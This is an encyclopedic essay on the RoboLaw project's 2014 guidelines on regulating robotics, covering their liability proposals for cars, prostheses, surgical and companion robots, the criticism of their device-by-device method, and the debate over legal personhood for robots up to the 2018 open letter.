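# Reception and criticism of Erica Palmerini's RoboLaw guidelines

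## What the RoboLaw guidelines recommended

RoboLaw was a European research project on how the law should deal with robots. It ran from 2012 to 2014 under Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, and ended with a long set of recommendations to European lawmakers, the "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics". The guidelines cover four kinds of machine: driverless vehicles, robotic prostheses, surgical robots, and companion robots that look after elderly or disabled people. They make separate recommendations for each kind, mostly about who should pay when the machine hurts someone. Lawyers and policymakers have since argued about whether it was sensible to divide the subject by kind of machine, and about a short suggestion that the law might treat some robots as persons.

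The European Commission paid €1.4m of RoboLaw's €1.9m cost, according to an Economist article that Siegel excerpted on Robohub in *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) lists the four partner universities as Sant'Anna, Tilburg in the Netherlands, Reading in the United Kingdom and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, and describes RoboLaw as the first project wholly about law and robotics to be funded by the Commission's research programmes. The team released the guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee two days later. The guidelines run to more than two hundred pages, according to Lexing's *RoboLaw* (2015).

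Palmerini coordinated the project and edited the guidelines, but lawyers, engineers and philosophers wrote them together. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, Tilburg studied cars, Sant'Anna and Munich studied surgical robots, and Sant'Anna alone studied prostheses and care robots. The team also met insurers, carmakers, trade unions, "cyborg associations" and surgeons who operate with robots.

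Palmerini wrote a shorter companion paper for the Parliament with Andrea Bertolini, then a postdoctoral researcher at Sant'Anna. It appeared in the workshop's collected papers, *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*, by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), with a note on who wrote each part. Palmerini wrote on Europe's role, fundamental rights, healthcare robotics and human enhancement. Bertolini wrote the chapters on liability and standards, so the paper's passage on robot personhood is Bertolini's.

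### A functional perspective instead of a definition

Bertolini started from the premise that existing law already applies to robots. In a piece for a general audience, Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014), Bertolini imagined someone inventing a time machine tomorrow. If the first traveller failed to come back, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under some existing rule. On this view, lawmakers should ask what the existing rules encourage people to do and whether that is desirable. The project called this a functional perspective. An odd consequence for engineers who dislike regulation is that leaving the law alone is a way of blocking a device that existing rules discourage.

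The RoboLaw guidelines based their view of what is desirable on fundamental rights, above all those in the EU's Charter. Palmerini used the Charter to set limits, up to a ban or moratorium where careful design cannot stop a robot from harming dignity or privacy. She also used it as a reason for lawmakers to favour some robots with easier rules, especially those that help sick, old or disabled people.

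On this view, a robot's technical features determine very little about how the law should treat it. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both run unattended, but only the car could change how people travel and how planners design cities. Even a system that learns from data or experience gets no special legal treatment just because it learns. Bertolini allowed one exception in principle, for "strong autonomy", meaning the ability to set one's own goals, but considered it science fiction and unwelcome anyway, since people want robots to do what they are told.

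The team also declined to define "robot". The word comes from fiction, and the obvious definitions misclassify some machines. "A machine that works by itself", for example, includes cash dispensers but excludes surgical robots, which a surgeon controls throughout. Instead, the team described machines along five dimensions: what the machine consists of, how far it runs without human control, its task, where it works, and how it interacts with people. Leenes and colleagues later proposed a tentative criterion, the ability to run a program, but it is broad enough to include traffic lights.

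The guidelines consider each type of robot separately, on the view that robots have too little in common for a single law to make sense. In each chapter, engineers first explain how the device works and what still limits it. An ethical analysis comes next. For cars, the Tilburg group concluded that safety is one value among several, and that a society may sometimes put freedom, privacy, equality or even the pleasure of driving ahead of it. Finally, lawyers work out which rules apply, what incentives those rules create and, where the incentives are bad, what could replace them.

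The team chose devices partly for their novelty and likely effect on society, and partly based on what the group's engineers knew. It left out drones and military robots. Bertolini thought the method would work for any robot. In *RoboLaw: Towards a European framework for robotics regulation* (2016), Palmerini, Battaglia and other colleagues later considered whether the findings on liability and ethics might also apply to other technologies.

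Palmerini suggested that Europe combine non-binding and binding rules. She liked that codes of conduct and technical standards adapt quickly. But compliance is voluntary, so firms get little certainty, and a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deals with safety but not dignity or privacy. A non-binding European code could follow the model of the Commission's 2008 code for nanotechnology research, while liability, privacy, safety standards and staff qualifications might need binding EU rules. Bertolini also argued that Europe should act quickly because robots will arrive there regardless, and if it delays, they will reflect the standards and values of countries like China or South Korea.

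### Product liability and its chilling effect

Most of the recommendations respond to one law, the EU's 1985 product liability directive. The EU adopted a replacement in 2024, but the old rules still govern products that reach the market before 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, a producer pays for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the producer was not careless. Marini and Aprea (2015) explain the relevant articles in *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*. The victim must prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how the seller presents it, its reasonably foreseeable uses, and when it went on the market. Under the development-risk defence, the producer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it marketed the product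 did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

Bertolini thought these rules served nobody very well. Proving that a design is defective takes complex litigation, so less of the money reaches victims, and some never sue. Producers cannot tell beforehand what they will owe. Bertolini also thought the rules had not made products appreciably safer. The authors worried most about a "technology-chilling effect", in which a firm declines to build a useful device because it cannot price the risk.

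Their case for this effect rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. The Tilburg study of cars, as CORDIS reports it, found only that a chilling effect was "a distinct possibility". Bertolini's main evidence that safety does not decline without lawsuits came from the United States, where a law shielded aircraft makers from litigation and accidents did not increase. The comparison is loose because that law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, does not exempt the makers of new machines. It covers small aircraft outside scheduled airline service, and generally bars suits only once an aircraft or part is eighteen years old.

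Bertolini proposed separating two functions of product liability, keeping products safe and compensating victims. Narrow technical standards would handle safety. The existing European directives were far too broad for this; the one on medical devices applied to both surgical gloves and exoskeletons. Independent expert bodies, such as the European standards organisations, would write separate requirements for each class of device, for example upper-limb prostheses, and update them often. A binding law would require producers to meet these standards before selling their devices.

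The guidelines set out three options for compensation. A liability exemption protects the producer but by itself leaves the victim with nothing. A cap makes costs more predictable, but the victim must still win a case, and the right amount is hard to set because a high cap may have no effect while a low one undercompensates victims. A no-fault scheme pays from a fund or insurance without proof of fault or a defect, so payment is quick and certain, though usually smaller. Bertolini acknowledged the standard objection that people take less care when a fund covers the damage, and replied that safety standards, administrative penalties and criminal law could partly address this.

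The plan relies heavily on standards bodies, but the two halves of the companion paper are slightly at odds about them. In her chapter, Palmerini doubts whether private rule-makers will put constitutional values ahead of their own interests. In his chapters, Bertolini would have them decide when a device is safe enough to free its maker from lawsuits. The two positions are compatible if the standards cover only physical safety, as the authors seem to have intended, but much still depends on how independent the standards bodies are.

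### Driverless vehicles

In 2014, nobody could say when a driverless car was defective, because nobody knew how much safety people were entitled to expect from one. The guidelines offer two possible standards, which Aprea describes. Under the first, driverless cars must be statistically safer than cars with human drivers, and a car is defective if it causes an accident that an ordinary driver could have avoided. Under the second, a driverless car must be safer than the best human driver, and it is defective if it causes an accident that the best driver would have avoided. Once cars met the second standard, no safety objections would remain.

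The first standard's statistic and its test for a defect can give different results. A fleet could crash far less often than human drivers and still have a few crashes that any human would have avoided, each of which would count as a defect.

The guidelines recommended compensating victims through insurance, preferably on the same terms across the EU so that cars could cross borders. In one version, the owner must insure the vehicle against damage to third parties. Aprea says the producer buys the policy, but Bertolini puts the duty on the owner in both the companion paper and the Robohub article. The insurer pays the victim and may then try to recover the money from the producer. Bertolini recognized that this recovery would preserve most of the chilling effect, because the producer would still face a lawsuit from the insurer, and so suggested that lawmakers could exempt producers whose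 vehicles were certified as meeting the technical standards.

In the other version, victims claim from their own insurer or from a special fund, and need only prove that a driverless car was involved in the accident. Users and producers could share the cost. The Tilburg group thought Sweden's system, which uses this kind of first-party insurance, deserved serious consideration.

It is less clear how much liability should remain with the manufacturer. The Tilburg group wanted insurance to soften the chilling effect while product liability continued to push carmakers towards safety, which suggests that carmakers would still be liable. Bertolini's exemption would remove that pressure and rely on certification. Maurice Schellekens, who wrote the car chapter of the guidelines, still took the milder view of the chilling effect a year later. His *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability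 law* (2015) argued that legal uncertainty may delay the cars more than the state of the technology warrants, and that well-designed compulsory insurance could correct this.

### Robotic prostheses

A robotic hand turns its wearer's biological signals into movement. Because people wear it everywhere, the same fault could break a cup or, if the wearer is driving, kill people. Under the 1985 rules, the producer would be liable for all such harm, and Bertolini argued that a firm with high research costs and few customers might reasonably never start making the hands.

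The RoboLaw guidelines recommended a no-fault scheme for prostheses. A fund would cover every accident involving a prosthesis, unless someone caused it on purpose or it had a completely unrelated cause. Once a device had its safety certificate, the user could not sue the producer. Producers would pay into the fund through a tax or a percentage of the sale price, and states could add money as a form of support for disabled people.

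Prostheses have few potential buyers, whereas cars have millions and a large insurance market. Bertolini expected private insurers to avoid covering prostheses, which was the reason for preferring a fund that the state runs or at least subsidises. There was also a legal argument for special treatment, because the EU has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and Article 4 commits its parties to promoting the development and availability of assistive technology.

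### Surgical robots

The first recommendation concerned surgeons' training, because the surgeon remains in control of a surgical robot such as the da Vinci system. At the time, any doctor with access to a robot could operate with it, trained or not. The guidelines proposed a European certificate requiring lessons, simulator practice, participation in real operations and a final exam, with regular courses to renew it. Surgeons without the certificate would not be allowed to use the robots. A common certificate would also let qualified surgeons move between member states.

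The RoboLaw guidelines proposed separating liability for a surgeon's mistakes from liability for a surgical robot's failures. Surgeons would be liable for negligence under a single European standard, because remote surgery may put doctor and patient in different countries. Manufacturers faced the risk that patients might recast ordinary malpractice claims as product liability claims, which don't require proof of negligence. Bertolini feared this would keep new manufacturers out of a market that had only a handful worldwide. One possible solution was to limit the patient's right to sue the manufacturer. The patient could sue the surgeon for malpractice and the hospital for a failure of the machine, and the hospital could then make a claim against the manufacturer.

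The da Vinci records every command it receives during an operation, but patients and hospitals could not normally see the record. The guidelines recommended that, in return, patients should get this record on simple request.

### Companion robots

The recommendations for companion robots are more tentative, because the machines barely existed and might do almost anything. The worry about the 1985 rules was also the opposite here. Because so little was known about how such robots would behave in a home, producers might use the development-risk defence to escape liability, while users struggled to prove a malfunction. One proposed solution was a black box in each robot to record its inputs, interactions and choices.

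The other answer was legal personhood. Bertolini suggested that "in some cases" the law could treat a robot as a separate entity with its own capital, which would pay for any damage it caused. The robot might earn fees for its services, pay part of them to its owner as a dividend and keep the rest to cover future claims. Bertolini's model was the company, which is treated as a legal person for practical reasons, not because it is thought to have a mind. The people who supplied the capital would ultimately bear the cost. Bertolini conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results, a point that critics of the proposal could have used.

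Users would probably buy insurance against injury to themselves and others. Bertolini was uneasy about this because it would leave most of the cost with elderly and disabled people, and mentioned a no-fault scheme as an alternative without choosing between the two. Another proposal was that long-term care insurance, with tax relief for people who sign up young, could pay for buying or leasing the robot.

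### Human enhancement

A prosthesis that restores a lost function could also exceed natural ability, so the work on prostheses led the project to consider human enhancement. Palmerini, who wrote this part of the companion paper, found that the usual line between therapy and enhancement is blurred, because ideas of health and disability vary between cultures and change over time. Some deaf people, for example, refuse cochlear implants because they do not regard deafness as a disability. Yet health systems and insurers need to draw a line somewhere to decide what to pay for.

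Palmerini's case for a common European approach started from the constitutional values that member states share, such as dignity, autonomy and fair access to the technology. Palmerini argued that individual choice could not settle the matter alone, because enhancement could change what a whole society counts as normal. There were also practical reasons for a common approach. If one country bans an enhancement and its neighbour allows it, people will travel to get it, and the first country must then decide whether it can turn away the neighbour's enhanced citizens or forbid the neighbour's clinics to advertise. Medical devices already fell under strict European rules, but no comparable rules covered devices bought purely for enhancement. Palmerini conceded that the field apparently lay outside the EU's direct competence, and so asked only for an informed public debate, publicly funded research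 and EU guidelines. Palmerini left the content of those guidelines open beyond some general principles, including a right to refuse enhancement and protection from discrimination for people who do.

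## Praise and criticism of the device-by-device method

The surgical robot is probably the best argument for RoboLaw's device-by-device method. European law classed the da Vinci as a medical device and so, as Leenes and colleagues point out, treated it no differently from scissors and scalpels. The rules covered the machine's design and manufacture but not the surgeon, although much of the risk comes from how surgeon and machine work together. The surgeon has to read a 3D image and steer instruments with seven degrees of freedom. Someone drafting a law for all robots could easily have missed this risk, because most robots have no surgeon at the controls.

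The problems in the other chapters were just as specific to each device. Aprea reports in *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* that, according to the guidelines, the EU's definition of a medical device could cover a robot that monitors a patient's health, but not a companion robot that reminds its user to take medicine. For prostheses, the difficulty was deciding where the body ends. Leenes and colleagues suggest that a device its wearer cannot take off should have the legal protection of a body part. The police could then search it only under the rules for searching a person, and an office could not make the wearer remove it or switch it off, except perhaps for safety.

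The method also leaves open whether a particular robot needs new law. According to CORDIS, the project expected that some robots might need their own detailed rules, while lawmakers could adapt existing law for many others.

### Early supporters

RoboLaw's most useful supporter was Mady Delvaux, the MEP who led the European Parliament's report on robotics. That report became the Parliament's resolution of February 2017, a non-binding request to the European Commission for civil law rules on robots. In *A European perspective on robot law* (Weng, 2016), Delvaux said that RoboLaw "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament". She had learned of the project at a workshop in autumn 2014, found its results "very inspiring", and thought it would have been a shame not to respond to them.

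Strictly speaking, she praised the results, not the method. Her own report covered liability, ethics, safety standards, data protection, human enhancement, education and employment together, and asked for a legal framework for robotics as a whole. But she did want lawmakers to start with pressing cases such as self-driving cars and drones, which is closer to RoboLaw's approach.

The favourable 2015 Lexing article by Alain Bensoussan, a French technology lawyer, presents RoboLaw as opening the way to rules that protect people without holding back innovation. Most of the article is a sympathetic summary of the guidelines, but Bensoussan also observes that most of the legal and ethical questions about robots arise for much broader technologies, such as the internet of things. Liability, privacy and data protection raise similar questions in every field. He didn't offer this as an objection to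 the device-by-device method, but it is one of the better ones, because if the questions are the same everywhere, a team that studies robots one kind at a time will answer them repeatedly.

Luca Marini, who wrote the introduction to *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, counted the guidelines among the first and most significant results of the debate about robots. Like the RoboLaw team, he thought existing product law was inadequate because it ignored the differences between types of robot. He also accused the EU institutions of an "ostrich policy" of looking only at the benefits of robotics, for fear that rules would slow research. He did not direct that complaint at RoboLaw, and it would not fit well, since the team was asking for new rules.

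More support came from EPINET, an EU-funded project on how Europe assesses emerging technologies. In *Making autonomy in robotics and law*, Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues compared RoboLaw with a proposal by euRobotics, an industry-led network, for a green paper (a discussion document that may lead to legislation). The euRobotics authors wanted to keep ethical, legal and societal issues from becoming barriers to robotics. The EPINET team found RoboLaw more "human oriented" because it started from democracy and human rights, and recommended that Europe strengthen that approach.

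### Four devices, three of them for healthcare

Four devices is a small sample for a report called "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics", and three of the four belong to healthcare. According to CORDIS, the project chose this focus because the population is ageing, a shortage of carers is expected, and the EU can act on public health. These are good reasons to study healthcare robots, but they do not make healthcare robots typical. Several of the recommendations depend on what society owes to sick and disabled people, an argument that does not apply to warehouse robots.

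People could see at the time that omitting drones was a weakness. In the 2014 Robohub article, Bertolini called drones "certain to modify many aspects of our future lives", but the team had not studied them, partly because of the limits of its engineers' expertise. Less than two years later, Delvaux named drones alongside self-driving cars as a problem that needed rules soon. The team also left out military robots, which Bertolini thought raised many complex political questions. That omission mattered less for the Parliament, whose report excluded them too.

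Bertolini replied that the method would suit any robot and that the team would study more robots if it got more funding. This is a fair defence of the method, but it was no help to a lawmaker who wanted advice about drones in 2014.

The project's research was also broader than its guidelines. Before choosing its four devices, the team surveyed five legal topics for robots of all kinds: safety and consumer regulation, liability, intellectual property, privacy, and whether a machine can make a contract. It compared the law in several European countries, the United States, Japan and China.

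It is less clear how finely a lawmaker should divide robots up. The chapter on companion robots distinguishes robots that work in a home, in an apartment building and in the street, following an earlier European project called ROBOT-ERA. A robot that helped someone out of bed, took them down in the lift and carried their shopping home would fall into all three categories. The EPINET team raised a similar problem, though not about RoboLaw. It warned that robots would increasingly cross from one sector into another as they moved about more freely, making them harder to regulate.

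### Software agents and general-purpose AI

RoboLaw's classification of robots included "softbots", programs that act on someone's behalf without a physical body. The companion paper in the collection by Heusel and colleagues lists them next to driverless cars and artificial limbs. But none of the four case studies is about a softbot, so a whole class of robot in the team's own classification received no recommendations. The general survey discusses whether software agents should be able to make contracts, and reports that every legal system it covered treated robots as mere tools of the people they acted for. That leaves open how victims should get compensation when a softbot causes damage.

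The guidelines do not cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. No market for such models existed in 2014, so critics can fault the omission only with hindsight, but it is still a useful test of Bertolini's statement that the method works for any device. The method depends on knowing what a device does, who will buy it and whom it might hurt. Lawyers would know little of this about a general-purpose model, since the same model might run in a care robot, a car and an accountant's software. Lawmakers could still study each product separately, but the firm that trained the model might then face different rules for the same flaw, depending on who had bought it. The EU met this problem when it wrote its AI Act.

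RoboLaw studied one device with no fixed use, the robotic hand, and part of its argument for a no-fault fund might extend to general-purpose AI. The case for AI would be weaker, though, because the argument also relied on the small market for prostheses and their value to disabled people.

### Learning systems

According to RoboLaw's companion paper, the choice to adopt new rules should not "mainly" depend on whether a machine can learn. Learning can still matter under this position, though it is easy to misread RoboLaw as claiming otherwise. The position seems right for simple cases, since a vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat hardly needs its own law.

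The project's general survey gave a more worrying picture. According to CORDIS's summary, damage may result from a combination of hardware, self-learning software, sensors and unpredictable surroundings, which makes its cause hard to prove. Firms then struggle to estimate their liability, and the legislature may have to intervene. The guidelines also warn that makers of companion robots might escape liability through the development-risk defence.

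Suppose a companion robot reminds an old man to take his heart pills and adapts to his preferences. He snaps at it whenever it wakes him from his nap, so over a few months it learns to skip the afternoon reminder, and he ends up in hospital. Under the 1985 product liability directive, he has to prove that the robot was defective. The producer can argue that the robot worked properly when he bought it and that any defect arose later. The producer can also invoke the development-risk defence by arguing that nobody could have known the robot would pick up this habit.

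The man has a decent answer to both arguments. Perhaps the defect was a design that allowed the robot to drop medical reminders at all, and that design was there from the start. The defence might also fail because engineers already knew that learning systems can acquire unwanted behaviour. A court could rule for either side, and the result might depend on the country, because the directive let member states opt out of the defence, as the University of York's *Understanding the requirements of rules and regulations* explains.

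The black box that the guidelines recommended would help the man show what had happened, but it would not settle whether behaviour learned after sale counts as a defect. The same legal question would arise for a car that had learned to brake late or an artificial hand that had learned to grip too hard. A difficulty that many devices share seems to need a shared rule. The most serious problem with the device-by-device method is that a lawmaker who takes the devices one at a time may solve the difficulty for some and overlook it for others.

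One reply comes from RoboLaw's functional perspective, which holds that lawmakers should step in because victims cannot prove their claims, whether the machine learns or is merely complicated. That is reasonable, but some who liked the guidelines disagreed. Marini thought that the hardest legal questions concerned "cognitive" robots as a group, since neither the maker nor the user can foresee what they will do. He cited a July 2015 experiment at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, in which a small humanoid robot called Nao solved a logic puzzle meant to test self-awareness. Solving one puzzle is weak evidence of self-awareness, but the worry about unpredictable behaviour doesn't depend on self-awareness. The EPINET team also expected responsibility to become harder to assign as robots learned more, because so many people design, train and use them. It wanted lawmakers to think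 about responsibility across the whole network of these people.

Later EU law has paid more attention to learning than RoboLaw thought necessary. The new Machinery Regulation, which applies in full from 2027, addresses machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. But Mahler's *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) describes the regulation as a limited and conservative response to the Parliament's 2017 request for a law on smart robots.

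### Specific rules or general ones

Members of the RoboLaw team returned to the problem in 2017, when Leenes and colleagues described a dilemma between technology-neutral rules and legal certainty. Rules that target harmful effects without naming a technology stay useful longer as the technology changes. But the more abstract a rule is, the harder it is for a firm to know what the rule requires.

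The team took different sides in different cases. It warned against assuming that the law always lags behind, since ordinary liability law has coped quite well with many inventions. For implants and prostheses, it thought that making the law more neutral would not be enough. Much of the law relies on distinguishing persons from things, and a limb wired into someone's nervous system is hard to classify as either. Lawmakers would first have to decide what they wanted to protect by protecting the body.

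Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and civil liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, again argued that rules should be specific to each technology. Bertolini proposed a "Risk Management Approach", in which lawmakers would identify the party best able to control and manage the risk of each technology and make that party strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). Victims would then have a single party to sue. In the example of the heart pills, the man would at least know whom to sue, and might not need to argue about when the robot became defective. Bertolini applied the approach to four case studies, much as RoboLaw had examined individual devices.

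This answers much of the complaint about repetition, because the separate rules follow from one general principle. Bertolini also accepted that some of the law should be general. According to AI4Media's *Safety and Liability AI Initiatives*, the study rejects a one-size-fits-all approach but recommends making product liability law more technology-neutral and adding special regimes for particular technologies.

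Another study for the Parliament, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), moved further from the original method by addressing "high-risk AI systems", a much broader category than "robotic prostheses". It recommended making a single operator strictly liable for such systems, so that member states would not each write their own rules.

### Developers, regulators and industry

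Roboticists published little comment on the guidelines themselves. The closest example is *Hot topic* (2014), which the robotics news site Robohub published the day after the guidelines came out and which pointed readers to RoboLaw. It reported a worry, especially among people in research and development, that regulation could hold robotics back before the field had a chance to grow. This worry was about regulation in general, and Bertolini had tried to answer it by arguing that existing law was already discouraging the development of some robots.

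Drukarch, Calleja and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar who works on robots, criticise the way rules for robots are made, arguing that information flows only from rule-makers to developers. Regulators and standards bodies write rules in abstract categories, and compliance tools help developers follow them. When a developer finds that a rule does not fit a particular machine, the rule-makers may never hear about it.

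They proposed using the compliance tools to collect this information. The LIAISON project tried this with the COVR Toolkit, an online guide that helps developers find the relevant standards and assess the risks of robots that work close to people. The researchers tested their model on three standards, including the one for personal care robots. They criticised robot governance in general and did not single out RoboLaw. They supported RoboLaw in one respect, because they thought a developer concerned with one particular machine would find technology-neutral rules hard to follow.

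RoboLaw consulted people who make and use robots. It sent out online questionnaires and held three meetings, in Reading, Munich and Pisa, between June 2013 and January 2014. The surgeons whom the team interviewed agreed with at least one recommendation, that the law should set requirements for anyone operating with a robot. But the consultation ended before the guidelines came out, so it could not show whether the recommendations still suited later machines. This matters more for RoboLaw than for a general law, because detailed rules about one kind of machine go out of date sooner. Bertolini's plan for standards bodies to frequently revise their requirements would have helped keep the safety rules up to date, but not the liability rules.

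Listening more to developers risks letting industry shape the law. Rommetveit, van Dijk and Gunnarsdóttir (2019), in *Make Way for the Robots!*, studied more than 300 documents, conducted seven interviews and held a two-day workshop with people from robotics, law and ethics. They concluded that industry dominated Europe's robotics agenda. In a 2009 strategy, industry listed 66 gaps in technology and knowledge and declared that it would be the main driver in closing them. In 2014 the industry network entered a formal partnership with the Commission. Roboticists at the workshop complained of having to "follow the money", and lawyers there said they too felt pressure from industry, science and engineering.

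The euRobotics green paper shows how industry's priorities could enter legal work. It was meant to cover only problems specific to autonomous robots, so it tested each problem by replacing the word "robot" with "device" and checking whether the problem disappeared. Privacy, equality and dignity remained problems after the replacement, because other technologies raise them too, and the green paper took them no further. RoboLaw's method has an advantage here, since it kept such issues in by examining what each robot might do to people's rights, whether or not other machines did the same.

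Rommetveit and colleagues present RoboLaw as the human-centred alternative to the green paper, and note that it was written mainly by legal scholars, outside the industry's strategy. This contrast is somewhat overstated. The passages they quote on human rights come from the executive summary of the companion paper and from one of Palmerini's chapters, but Bertolini's chapters on liability start from a concern that industry shared, that the law may stop firms from building useful machines. According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the research began with a request from researchers and manufacturers for a clearer legal framework. However, RoboLaw usually justified its help for producers by the benefit to patients and disabled people, which the green paper had less reason to do once it had set the ethical issues aside.

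The green paper and the RoboLaw guidelines both seem to have influenced the Parliament's 2017 report. Rommetveit and colleagues connect the Parliament's interest in copyright for works made by robots to the green paper and, more tentatively, its emphasis on safety, privacy, dignity and autonomy to RoboLaw. They also complain that European law-making on robots had become speculative, and that planning for imagined machines can distract from problems people already have. They point out that the Parliament's report opened by citing science fiction. Their complaint is about the whole field and applies only partly to RoboLaw. Surgeons were already operating with the da Vinci when the RoboLaw team studied it, but companion robots, for which Bertolini suggested legal personhood, barely existed.

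## The dispute over legal status for robots

Bertolini's suggestion that a companion robot might be a legal person takes up only a few short paragraphs. Lawyers who think learning machines no longer fit the old division between persons and things can object that RoboLaw still treats nearly every robot as a thing. Others can object to its making any exception, because they think only people and their organisations should owe compensation. Few critics named RoboLaw when making either objection. Most were responding to the European Parliament's 2017 resolution, which included a broader version of the idea.

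### Personhood as a way of paying for damage

RoboLaw started from the premise that robots are things. In the 2014 Robohub article, Bertolini wrote that even a robot that makes decisions without supervision is a product for people to use, not an agent in philosophy or law. Only "strong autonomy" would require the law to treat it as a being with rights and duties.

The proposal to give companion robots their own capital, as a company has, rests on a separate argument. Bertolini's companion paper in the collection by Heusel and colleagues gave the purpose as "shielding the humans behind the robot". He also saw two uses that had little to do with accidents. Investors could hold shares in a robot, making it easier to trade the robot and divide its earnings, and the robot could carry out expressly authorised transactions, such as a sale.

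For Bertolini, whether a robot should have a company's legal status depends on whether the arrangement is useful. A very simple machine could therefore qualify, and lawmakers could withdraw the status if it stopped being useful. One can accept this argument without believing that the robot has interests of its own. Whether a robot deserves rights is a separate question, which depends on features of the robot itself, such as whether it is conscious or can suffer.

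The arrangement would suit some owners better than others. If a firm owns the robot and rents it to an old woman, her fees build up a fund that can pay her, or a visitor, after an accident. If she owns the robot, she would pay fees to it and get part of them back as a dividend. She would also have to provide the capital from her savings, although Bertolini was uneasy about leaving elderly users with the cost of accidents.

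The project's general survey looked at what lawmakers would have to settle first. According to CORDIS, legal persons such as companies must be registered and have property. A registered robot would need a way to prove its identity, lawmakers would have to devise a way for it to own things, and someone would have to represent it in court. Contracts would raise smaller problems. Programmers could make a robot state clearly that it intends to enter a contract, but the team was unsure whether robots could behave reasonably when the law expects the parties to do so.

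Leenes and colleagues, including Palmerini and Bertolini, wrote in 2017 that regulation is aimed at the people who design, build or work with robots. They said this would be so at least until robots acquire a legal capacity to act, which might happen "somewhere in the longer term".

### The case for going further

Luca Marini argued in *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* that the unpredictable behaviour of cognitive robots might lead the law to recognise them as persons in their own right. His co-author Isabella Aprea was more cautious. In her part of the article, she stressed that RoboLaw did not ascribe consciousness to robots and that it suggested legal status only for companion robots, which would help in the home and perhaps handle some financial transactions.

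Marini has a point that unpredictable robots make it harder to decide who should pay, but it does not follow that the robot should. Dogs are unpredictable too, and the law generally makes their owners liable. Marini's argument for personhood needs a further premise, either that robots have something like a mind or that a separate fund would compensate victims better. He cited the self-awareness experiment with the Nao robot as evidence for the first, while RoboLaw relied on the second.

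Mady Delvaux, who led the Parliament's report, was concerned with liability. In the 2016 interview with Weng, she asked whether an owner should still be liable for damage caused by a smart robot that makes its own decisions. She called electronic personality, a legal status under which the robot itself would owe compensation, "a possible way forward" for robots with advanced AI and the ability to learn. But she said it "could be an option later, in a second step", once lawmakers had dealt with more pressing problems. Her position was more cautious than Marini's, but it covered many more machines than Bertolini's proposal, because she selected robots by their abilities rather than, as he did, by their use.

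### Paragraph 59(f) of the 2017 resolution

The idea entered the Parliament's work on 31 May 2016 with a draft report, Delvaux's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). It proposed that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for damage. The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), no longer mentioned rights. Paragraph 59(f) raised the possibility of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", but only "in the long run".

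The Parliament asked the Commission only to study this option. It came last in a list of six, after compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Paragraph 56 stated that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Even so, personhood dominated news coverage of the committee's vote on the report. The Robohub opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called this "a great shame" because the report had much else to recommend it, above all a proposed code of ethical conduct for roboticists.

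Like RoboLaw's suggestion, paragraph 59(f) treats legal status as a means of paying for damage. But it covers the most sophisticated autonomous robots of any kind, and the Parliament had different reasons for considering it. In the recitals, which give the grounds for the resolution, the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools. It concluded that their autonomy "raises the question of their nature" and of whether the law needs a new category for them. RoboLaw had rejected this argument when it adopted a functional perspective.

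Bertolini also explained where the robot's money would come from, which paragraph 59(f) does not, although the funds and register in the earlier options could fill the gap. One of those options, paragraph 59(c), would have made personhood largely unnecessary for his purpose, because it would have allowed manufacturers, programmers, owners and users to have limited liability if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance.

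RoboLaw plausibly influenced paragraph 59(f), but nobody has shown that the paragraph came from it. Delvaux said that RoboLaw had laid the cornerstone of the Parliament's work, and the legal affairs committee had received Bertolini's passage on personhood in September 2014. However, she did not connect electronic personality to RoboLaw in the interview, and the resolution's opening citations do not include the project. The idea also predated the guidelines. Leenes and colleagues cite scholars who had written about the responsibility and legal standing of artificial agents since 2004. The paragraph's wording most closely matches Delvaux's own description of robots that make autonomous decisions or "interact with third parties independently".

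### The open letter of 2018

The best-known objection came from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. She had advised the Parliament's legal affairs committee in 2016 and urged it to resist calls for legal personality based on science fiction. While the Commission was drafting its strategy on AI and robotics, Nevejans (2018) warned in a call for signatures that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots, and quoted paragraph 59(f) as the source of the idea.

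More than 150 people signed at first, including politicians, industry leaders and scientists, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019). By 8 June, 257 had signed, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that the signatories called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought that the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots and had based its view of them partly on science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements" (quoted in Gizmodo).

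The signatories rejected three existing models for a robot's legal status. They argued that treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to UP' Magazine's summary of their argument, a robot could not be treated like a company because a company has people who represent and direct it. The third model was the trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are very complicated, would not solve the liability problem, and would still need a human trustee.

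The first objection does not apply to RoboLaw, because Bertolini never proposed treating robots like natural persons. Companies can owe debts without being entitled to dignity or citizenship.

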